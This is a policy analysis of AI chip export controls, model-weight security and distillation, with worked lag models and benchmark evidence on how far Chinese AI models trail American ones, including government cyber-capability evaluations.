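Suppose that without strong security, an attempted theft has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. A rival that fails has to train its own model. The rival's expected lag is then 0.3 times its lag if the theft succeeds plus 0.7 times its lag if the theft fails.

| Policies | Lag if theft succeeds | Lag if theft fails | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 month | 3 months | 2.4 months |
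| Chip controls only | 1 month | 12 months | 8.7 months |
| Security only | Theft impossible | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both | Theft impossible | 12 months | 12 months |

Chip controls now add 6.3 months alone and 9 months when security is already in place. Security adds 0.6 months alone and 3.3 months when chip controls are already in place. The policies are still complements, but each has some effect alone.

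If the probability of theft is *p*, the gains in months are:

- chip controls alone: 9 × (1 − *p*)
- security alone: 2 × *p*
- security added to chip controls: 11 × *p*

As theft becomes more likely, chip controls alone achieve less and the two policies depend on each other more. Chip controls alone gain 8.1 months when the chance of theft is 10 percent, but only 0.9 months when it is 90 percent. Chip controls alone gain more than security alone unless the chance of theft exceeds about 82 percent.

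The historical record does not provide a value for *p*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The value of *p* also has to cover theft from any developer with a suitable model. If three developers each had an independent 30 percent chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 66 percent. At that probability, chip controls alone would gain only about 3 months.

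Imperfect security can also help. If it halved the chance of theft to 15 percent, it would add about 1.7 months to what chip controls achieve, half of what perfect security would add.

With chip controls only, the lag is 12 months if the theft fails and 1 month if it succeeds, so the average of 8.7 months matches neither outcome. A government that needed a lead of at least six months for safety work would care more about the 30 percent chance of losing it than about the average.

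### If distillation offers a third route

Suppose the rival can also match the model in 5 months by distillation. The chance of theft is still 30 percent without strong security.

| Policies | Expected lag without distillation | Expected lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Chip controls only | 8.7 months | 3.8 months |
| Security only | 3 months | 3 months |
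| Both | 12 months | 5 months |

Distillation makes no difference without chip controls, because the rival can train an equal model in 3 months. With chip controls, the rival distils the American model in 5 months instead of spending 12 on its own training. Distillation therefore reduces the combined gain from the two policies from 9.6 months to 2.6. The policies are still complements, but each adds only 0.6 months to the value of the other.

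Neither better protection of weights nor a longer delay to the rival's own training could raise the lag above 5 months. Stopping distillation would add 7 months to the lag with both policies in place, but nothing without chip controls. Limits on distillation therefore also complement chip controls. If distillation took only 2 months, chip controls would not lengthen the lag, because even a rival with plenty of chips would distil rather than train its own model.

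These results assume that distillation transfers the whole capability and that chip controls don't slow it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper that favours government action, acknowledges disagreement about how well distillation works. A stronger model's outputs do not always improve the model trained on them, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. If chip controls lengthened distillation from 5 months to 8, the lag with both policies would be 8 months.

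### If the amount of AI work matters

A country with few chips can do less with AI than a country with many, even if their models are equally good. For example, the Chinese developer Zhipu had to limit daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the earlier number because demand overwhelmed its servers, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*.

A simple measure of the rival's deployed capability is the quality of its model multiplied by its compute. Suppose quality is 1 with a stolen model and 0.5 without one, and compute is 1 without chip controls and 0.1 with them. Suppose also that theft always succeeds unless security is strong.

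| Policies | Model quality | Compute | Deployed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip controls only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Security only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The aim is now to make the last column small. Chip controls reduce it by 0.9 when security is weak but by only 0.45 when security is strong. Security reduces it by 0.5 without chip controls but by only 0.05 with them. The policies are therefore substitutes, even though theft is still assumed to be certain. When only the lag counted, that assumption made chip controls useless on their own.

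A rival needs only one open route to catch up, so each policy achieves more if the other has closed a different route. But a rival needs both a good model and many chips to do a lot of AI work, so once it lacks one of them, taking away the other has less effect.

#### Differences and ratios

The policies are substitutes here only if we measure success by the absolute amount of capability removed. In percentage terms they are independent, because chip controls cut deployed capability by 90 percent whether or not the weights are secure, and security halves it with or without chip controls.

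Medical researchers face the same problem when they study how two causes of a disease combine. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) cites data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. The increase in risk from both exposures is much larger than the sum of the two separate increases. But asbestos alone multiplies the risk by about 6 and smoking alone by about 9, while the two together multiply it by about 41, which is less than the product of their separate effects, about 53. Whether the two causes seem to strengthen or partly offset each other therefore depends on whether researchers measure effects as differences in risk or as ratios.

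According to the tutorial, differences are usually the better guide to spending limited resources, because they show how many cases an intervention would prevent. If the harm from China's use of AI grows in proportion to the amount of AI work it can do, differences are the right measure and the policies are substitutes. If each halving of that amount is equally valuable, ratios are better. For the lags in the first three models, the policies are complements by either measure.

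#### Uses that need a minimum capability

Some harmful uses may require a minimum amount of deployed capability. If so, the policies can be either complements or substitutes even when the numbers are the same.

| Capability the use requires | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Either policy alone |
| 0.3 | Chip controls, with or without security |
| 0.07 | Only both policies together |
| 0.03 | Neither policy, nor both together |

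At 0.7, the second policy adds nothing once the first is in place. At 0.07, each policy is useless without the other.

This table assumes that more compute can make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that spending ten times as much compute on running a model improves it about as much as spending five times as much on training it. The essay adds that many methods of improving a model while it runs stop helping beyond a certain point. If a use requires a model of quality 0.8, for instance, even an unlimited number of copies of a 0.5 model may not be enough. Securing the stronger model's weights would then prevent that use and chip controls would not, as with the hacking campaign that needs only a few hundred chips.

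### The quantities behind the disagreement

Most of the dispute comes down to four quantities and a judgment about which outcome matters most.

| Quantity or judgment | Assumption in the models | Effect of a different assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft with weak security | 30 percent or certain | If theft is unlikely, chip controls work well alone |
| Time to train an equal model under chip controls | 12 months | If it is close to the time theft takes, guarding weights gains little |
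| Time to match a model by distillation | 5 months | If it is under 3 months, chip controls no longer lengthen the lag |
| Rival's compute under chip controls | A tenth of what it would otherwise have | If it rises towards the full amount, the controls no longer limit use of a stolen model |
| Outcome that matters most | Lag or deployed capability | Lag makes the policies complements; deployed capability can make them substitutes |

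Theft would undo chip controls only if it were likely and the controls were judged by how far rivals lag. The opposite argument, that guarding weights is pointless, assumes rivals can quickly train equal models despite the controls. If they needed 4 months instead of 12, and theft had a 30 percent chance of success, security would add only 0.9 months to their expected lag.

People who think chip controls still matter after model weights are stolen care mainly about deployed capability and expect China to stay short of chips. Sceptics of both policies expect that shortage to end. If training took 3 months with or without the controls, chip controls would gain no time and securing the weights would gain 0.6 months.

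The last row of the table depends partly on values. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about the policies, because one fears a single dangerous model in the wrong hands and the other fears an economy or army with millions of AI workers.

### What the models leave out

The lag models cover one attempt to match one American model. If a thief had an independent 30 percent chance of stealing each of five successive models, the chance of at least one success would be 83 percent. One success may be enough if the stolen model can do AI research or find software flaws. A stolen model could also help the thief train the next one, which would shorten the 12 months that the lag models treat as fixed.

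Chip controls may also make theft more likely. CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage and distillation among the ways Chinese developers have tried to overcome the controls, along with smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making their own. If the controls raised the chance of theft from 30 to 60 percent, they would gain 3 months on their own instead of 6.3, and adding security would gain another 6.6 months instead of 3.3. The higher chance of theft would therefore make the two policies stronger complements.

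Some attempts at theft would probably continue even if Washington lifted its chip export controls, because China's motives are mixed. Lohn notes that China has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips while still working to acquire expertise, hardware and models.

Securing model weights may also redirect a rival's spying toward algorithmic secrets, and stealing those could shorten the rival's own training. Gomes similarly argues that restricting access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

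Both sides can also adapt to new information. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) extended the nuclear delay models to projects of uncertain length and allowed the side causing the delays to revise its plan as it learned more. The US government could likewise tighten its limits on inference chips after discovering a theft, but a careful thief might use the model for months before anyone noticed.

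## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, and the value of guarding model weights depends heavily on that lag. Estimates differ because testers use different benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) and convert scores into months in different ways.

### How testers turn scores into months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which no American model was better. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal and averages the lag across all days.

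Small changes in the scores can move the lag by months. In mid-December 2025, the highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 at its release in mid-April, so American models had been clearly ahead for eight months. Epoch AI later revised its scores, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by about two points to 146.5, within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The first American model clearly ahead of it was then GPT-5, released in August 2025. By the same rule, the lag on the same day in December was just over four months instead of eight.

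The measured lag also depends on when models are tested. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Suppose a new Chinese model comes out every three months and always matches an American model from six months earlier. The lag is six months at each release and grows to nine months just before the next, so it averages seven and a half months.

A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, because the best models do not improve at a constant rate. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose by about 1.2 points a month between December 2025 and April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which implies a rise of roughly 2.3 points a month since April. A model eight points behind would trail by almost seven months at the first rate,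 but by only three and a half at the second.

### Overall capability

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months and reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first overtook the original GPT-4.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses a statistical method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

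p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The method's advantage is that testers learn more about strong models from a hard task than from an easy one that all those models solve.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance and gave the five fields equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800 on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It roughly matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

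Two other assessments by the same agency show that the gap is uneven. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 93 percent of the problems in a mathematics test, slightly more than GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the overall performance of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

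Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Between January and late May 2026, the leading open models in its data were all Chinese, so the result also applies to Chinese models. They were four months behind on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the seven-month one because it uses a more lenient rule. An open model counts as having caught up unless Epoch AI is about 95 percent confident that the closed model is better. The lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

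At lags of four to eight months, a theft that took two months would gain between two and six.

### Why private tests show wider gaps

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But CAISI estimated that V4 Pro trailed American models by eight months, using a set of benchmarks that included two whose tasks were not public.

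Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving the model much elsewhere, by training it on similar questions and adjusting it until the score goes up. The benchmark's questions and answers may also end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI notes evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open models work harder at raising public scores. Distillation may also contribute to the gap.

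Many public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models from those just behind them. The results below for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are from CAISI's assessment. GPT-5.5 came out about two months before GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
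| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

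SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, so they offer the closest comparison between a public and a private test. The gap is about six times as wide on PortBench, the private test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

A benchmark's secrecy cannot fully explain the size of the gap. The two hacking benchmarks are public and still show wide gaps, perhaps because they are so hard that no model is close to a perfect score. And in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came second on a private benchmark of office work that Moonshot could not have seen. Models in this test produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents from large collections of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1,543 for the model, behind Claude Fable 5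 at 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501.

Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task in that test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmark scores usually don't reflect running time or cost, which matter more to a country that is short of chips.

### Hacking skills

The American and British governments have tested Chinese models most closely for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) from July, a week after the model's release. The testers used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory.

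The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws in the test. The American models achieved it for an average of 20.

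The second test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models succeeded six and seven times. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind in completing it at least once, but had not yet caught up in completing it most of the time.

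The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. This is also the relevant comparison for theft, since a thief who runs stolen weights can leave the filters out.

The hacking lag looks much smaller in months than these scores suggest. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's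 index.

The gap in scores is wide despite the short lag because American models improved so quickly in the spring of 2026. During such rapid improvement, a model only a few months behind can score much lower. The lag in hacking seems to be about as long as the lag overall, so these measurements give little support to the idea that Chinese models trail by a year in hacking while staying close on average.

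A Chinese model has since reached the level of those American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June. Less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so anyone could download a model with comparable skills in these tests. K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training.

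The best American models had improved again by then. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, presumably the one in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier. In that paper, both OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network on every completed run. The testers had not planted a route for an attacker to find, as they had in the network Kimi K3 faced.

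A model behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. The fixes that defenders make while Chinese models lag can therefore help an attacker if users are slow to install them.

### The standing in December 2026

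Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly brought China close to the top of the general rankings. In late October it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model's score as 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5.

By December its score was only 46 or 47, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The score fell because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index, as it does from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, two points more than its stronger successor scored in October.

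Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 65 points, 18 or 19 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes gives a gap of 11 to 12 points, but that figure seems to predate Fable 5.2. The highest-ranked Chinese model on 8 December was MiniMax-M4, in twelfth place with 47 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

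The article compares the 18-point gap with one of only four points in January, but the two figures come from different versions of the index. The new version gives private questions 60 percent of the weight and complex tasks for AI agents 55 percent. Both changes favour the American models. A little over a month earlier, the old version had shown K3.1 Pro three points behind Opus 5.5, while the new version showed a gap of 12 points between the best American and best Chinese models. The gap seems to have grown by 15 points since October, but about nine of those points therefore appear to come from the change of test and six from new models.

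Those six points are still a real change, since the best American score rose by seven points in that time and the best Chinese score by one. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 later scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

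EconoTimes cites a new Progress Index on which K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days. This is the shortest lag in any of these measurements, but matching one American model is easier than matching the best one available.

### American models that stay private

Testers usually compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. They may hold a model back because it is dangerous or expensive to run, or to avoid helping competitors.

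The measured American lead can be much larger when a comparison includes models that aren't generally available. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but CAISI was able to test it. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview increases the American lead from 19 points to 36.

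Published lags are therefore lower bounds on how far public Chinese models trail the best American models, released or not. The gap between the two countries is harder to bound, because Chinese developers also keep some capabilities private, as MiniMax did with M4.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The safest way to judge the trend is to compare results from the same tester.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
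|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 14 months (May 2024) | 8 months, or 4 on revised scores (December 2025) | Narrower |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| CAISI, overall capability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Slightly narrower |
| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Narrower, then steady |
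| Huxiu, from Artificial Analysis scores | 12 points (autumn 2026) | 18 points (December 2026) | Wider |

The lag has fallen far enough from its 14 months in 2024 that any reasonable method would show a decline. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also supports this, finding that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The changes of one or two months during 2026 mean much less, since revised scores or a stricter rule can move the result by at least as much.

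The evidence for late 2026 is mixed. In December, AISI judged that the lag in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July, while the gap in Artificial Analysis scores grew by half in little more than a month. Both can be true if American models are improving faster than before and Chinese models still trail them by the same number of months. But AISI's comparison used a Chinese model from October, and the lag has been growing since then in any area where no better Chinese model has appeared.

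## How much of the gap chip controls explain

Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, but they cannot show how much of that delay comes from chip controls. To work that out, we would need to know how far behind Chinese models would be if China could buy any chip, and nobody can observe that. Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, pay their researchers less and earn less from customers. Any of these could leave them behind even without the controls.

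### Chips, money and talent

Anthropic wants stricter controls and calls the existing ones "incredibly successful". Yet in its May 2026 paper, it also says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital, as well as the chips, to compete at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Even without export controls, a company with a tenth of the money could buy only roughly a tenth of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

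The controls may have caused some of the Chinese companies' shortage of money. A company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to build data centres, and one that can serve few customers earns little to invest. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that before October 2022, leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones. American companies now spend far more. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, setting off an investment boom in the United States, so either the controls or the boom could explain the change.

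A rough calculation shows how much depends on the China that nobody can observe. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that better methods multiply the value of compute threefold each year and that developers use 4.6 times as much of it. Together these amount to a 13.8-fold increase in effective compute. If a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has less compute, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(13.8)

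A tenfold gap in compute therefore causes a lag of about 10.5 months. The share of that lag due to the controls depends on how large the compute gap would have been without them.

| Compute gap if there had been no controls | Lag that would have remained | Lag due to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10.5 months | None |
| Fivefold | 7.5 months | 3 months |
| Twofold | 3 months | 7.5 months |
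| None | None | 10.5 months |

The measured lag is shorter than 10.5 months, which may be because Chinese developers are making up part of the deficit by copying and distillation, or by putting a larger share of their chips into training. Progress has also sped up since Epoch AI made these estimates, and when the frontier moves faster, the same gap in compute corresponds to fewer months. The table gives only a rough idea of how large the disagreement is. Readers who think Chinese companies would have matched American spending without the controls will attribute most of the lag to them, while those who think the companies would still have had much less to spend will attribute a few months at most.

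### DeepSeek V3 and R1

Both supporters and critics of the controls cite DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which many people took for the whole cost of building the model.

DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure covered only the successful training run. The figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the compute for serving users. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. That estimate is the price of equipment that lasts for years, so it isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's figure, which is the rent for a single run. SemiAnalysis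 also credited them with at least 10,000 H800s. Those chips alone could have completed the reported run in 12 days, so the run used only a small part of the computing power that DeepSeek needed to develop the model.

Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China because American officials had misjudged how quickly it could modify its chips. CSIS's government sources said that the officials who wrote the October 2022 rules expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, while Nvidia spent years designing something new. But Nvidia builds spare parts and tiny fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty sections after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses to slow the links between finished A100s, which it then sold as A800s. The H800 took only slightly more work. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did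 not change the rules until October 2023.

DeepSeek also had chips from before the controls. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. Some reports say that DeepSeek also used banned H100s, which it would have good reason to hide. But many of V3's technical innovations are most useful on chips with slow links, which suggests that DeepSeek trained it on H800s.

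Critics of the controls conclude that a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to become efficient. CSIS replies that American companies were cutting the cost of AI at a similar pace, and that High-Flyer had cared about computing efficiency for years because it helps with fast trading. V3's low cost continued an existing trend. The shortage still probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for, since a company with H100s would have had less need to work around slow links between chips.

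Supporters of the controls prefer to quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the ban on advanced chips was. Liang had an interest in looser rules, but he was also telling a Chinese audience that the American policy was working, a message Beijing is unlikely to have encouraged.

V3 and R1 are good evidence that the 2022 rules failed to keep a skilled Chinese team far behind the frontier, but poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rules allowed. Chips that Nvidia sold lawfully in 2023 were still being used to train strong models in 2025, so a new restriction may take two years or more to show its full effect.

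### Where China's chips come from

If the controls had worked as written, China would have had few advanced American chips after October 2023. In practice it has obtained them in several ways.

| Source | Period | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| A100s bought before the controls | To mid-2022 | At least 10,000 at each of five companies |
| A800s, H800s and other legal Nvidia products | November 2022 to October 2023 | Over $9 billion in sales |
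| Chips Nvidia had downgraded for China | 2024 | About 1 million |
| Nvidia cards of all kinds shipped in China | 2025 | About 2.2 million |
| Chips made in Taiwan for Huawei through front companies | To 2024 | Over 2 million |
| Smuggled H100s | From early 2024 | Eight networks, each with over $100 million in sales |
| Chips rented abroad | To November 2026 | Enough to be decisive for at least one leading model |

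The entries are hard to add up. At an assumed average price of $20,000, $9 billion would buy 450,000 chips, but the $9 billion includes products that have little to do with AI. Chip counts can mislead even more. The downgraded chips of 2024 were presumably mostly H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's processing performance. A million of them would equal only 150,000 H100s for training, though they could match or beat a million H100s in some inference work. IDC's figure for 2025 also ignores how powerful the cards are.

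Sources also disagree about whether the million chips of 2024 reached China legally. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) says China reportedly imported them lawfully. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through "gray markets" since October 2022. The first account is more plausible, because Nvidia downgraded these chips so that it could sell them legally in China.

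Smuggling seems to have been rare while the H800 was legal, since buyers had little reason to pay for anything better. By early 2024, according to CSIS's industry sources, large operations were moving H100s. The news site The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, whose sales came to at least $800 million, or 20,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. The true total is probably much higher. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, a single developer had half as many chips as the 20,000 estimated for all eight networks. Smugglers have also learned to deceive inspectors, for example by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

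The front companies may have mattered more than the smugglers. Huawei obtained its two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. AI Frontiers describes the front company that ordered them as Huawei's largest supplier, ahead of China's own factories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while IDC counted about 812,000 shipped. Some of the difference could be stockpiled TSMC chips, which Huawei cannot replace.

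Chips rented abroad never enter China, so import figures omit them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model of July 2026. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Dean forecast that China would have about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that there were 16 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 1.9 million.

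These leaks mean that the measured lag reflects the controls as Washington has enforced them. Controls that also blocked the H800, the front companies and the rented data centres might have produced a much longer lag. They might also have produced a stronger Chinese response, since Chinese developers had little reason to go without American chips while they could still get them.

### Beijing's part in the shortage

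Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to license Nvidia's H200 for sale to China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales up to the US cap would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its expected level for 2026. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have had as much computing power as the American developer xAI had in its largest data centre, Colossus 2, in March.

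Few of these chips arrived, and Nvidia partly blames Chinese restrictions. American conditions, such as independent testing of every shipment, may have slowed sales too. But a good part of China's chip shortage in 2026 seems to have been Beijing's choice.

Whether that part is an effect of the controls is debatable. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei partly because Washington has shown that it can cut off supplies. Without the controls, Beijing might have let them buy Nvidia chips freely. But it was already funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Either way, if a Chinese developer fell behind in 2026 for lack of chips, that does not show what American policy can achieve alone, because Beijing could lift its own restrictions at any time.

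Chinese companies do not seem to share the government's priorities. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

### Whether skill can replace tenfold compute

A shortage of chips would matter little if Chinese developers could make up for it in other ways. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways developers could compete with rivals that have ten times their compute: finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It assessed whether each one helps developers with less compute more than those with more.

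Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will find better methods faster than richer ones, which can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's most important advances, including the first reasoning models and the architecture behind modern language models. Epoch AI expects inventions like DeepSeek's to remain exceptions.

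Copying is faster than discovery, and knowing that something works encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. American developers can copy Chinese methods just as easily, or more easily when the Chinese developer has published them.

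Training on a stronger model's outputs looked more promising. Epoch AI guesses that, for general capability, it shrinks the gap by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

Two of Epoch AI's estimates fit poorly with its conclusion. It estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and about 4 × 10^25 for o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed would fall by only about 30 percent in four months, whereas the estimate for R1 is 90 percent lower than the one for o1. However, Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", and neither figure includes experiments. Reasoning models were also so new that large improvements were still easy to find. Epoch AI names breakthroughs of this kind as the main reason its conclusion could be wrong.

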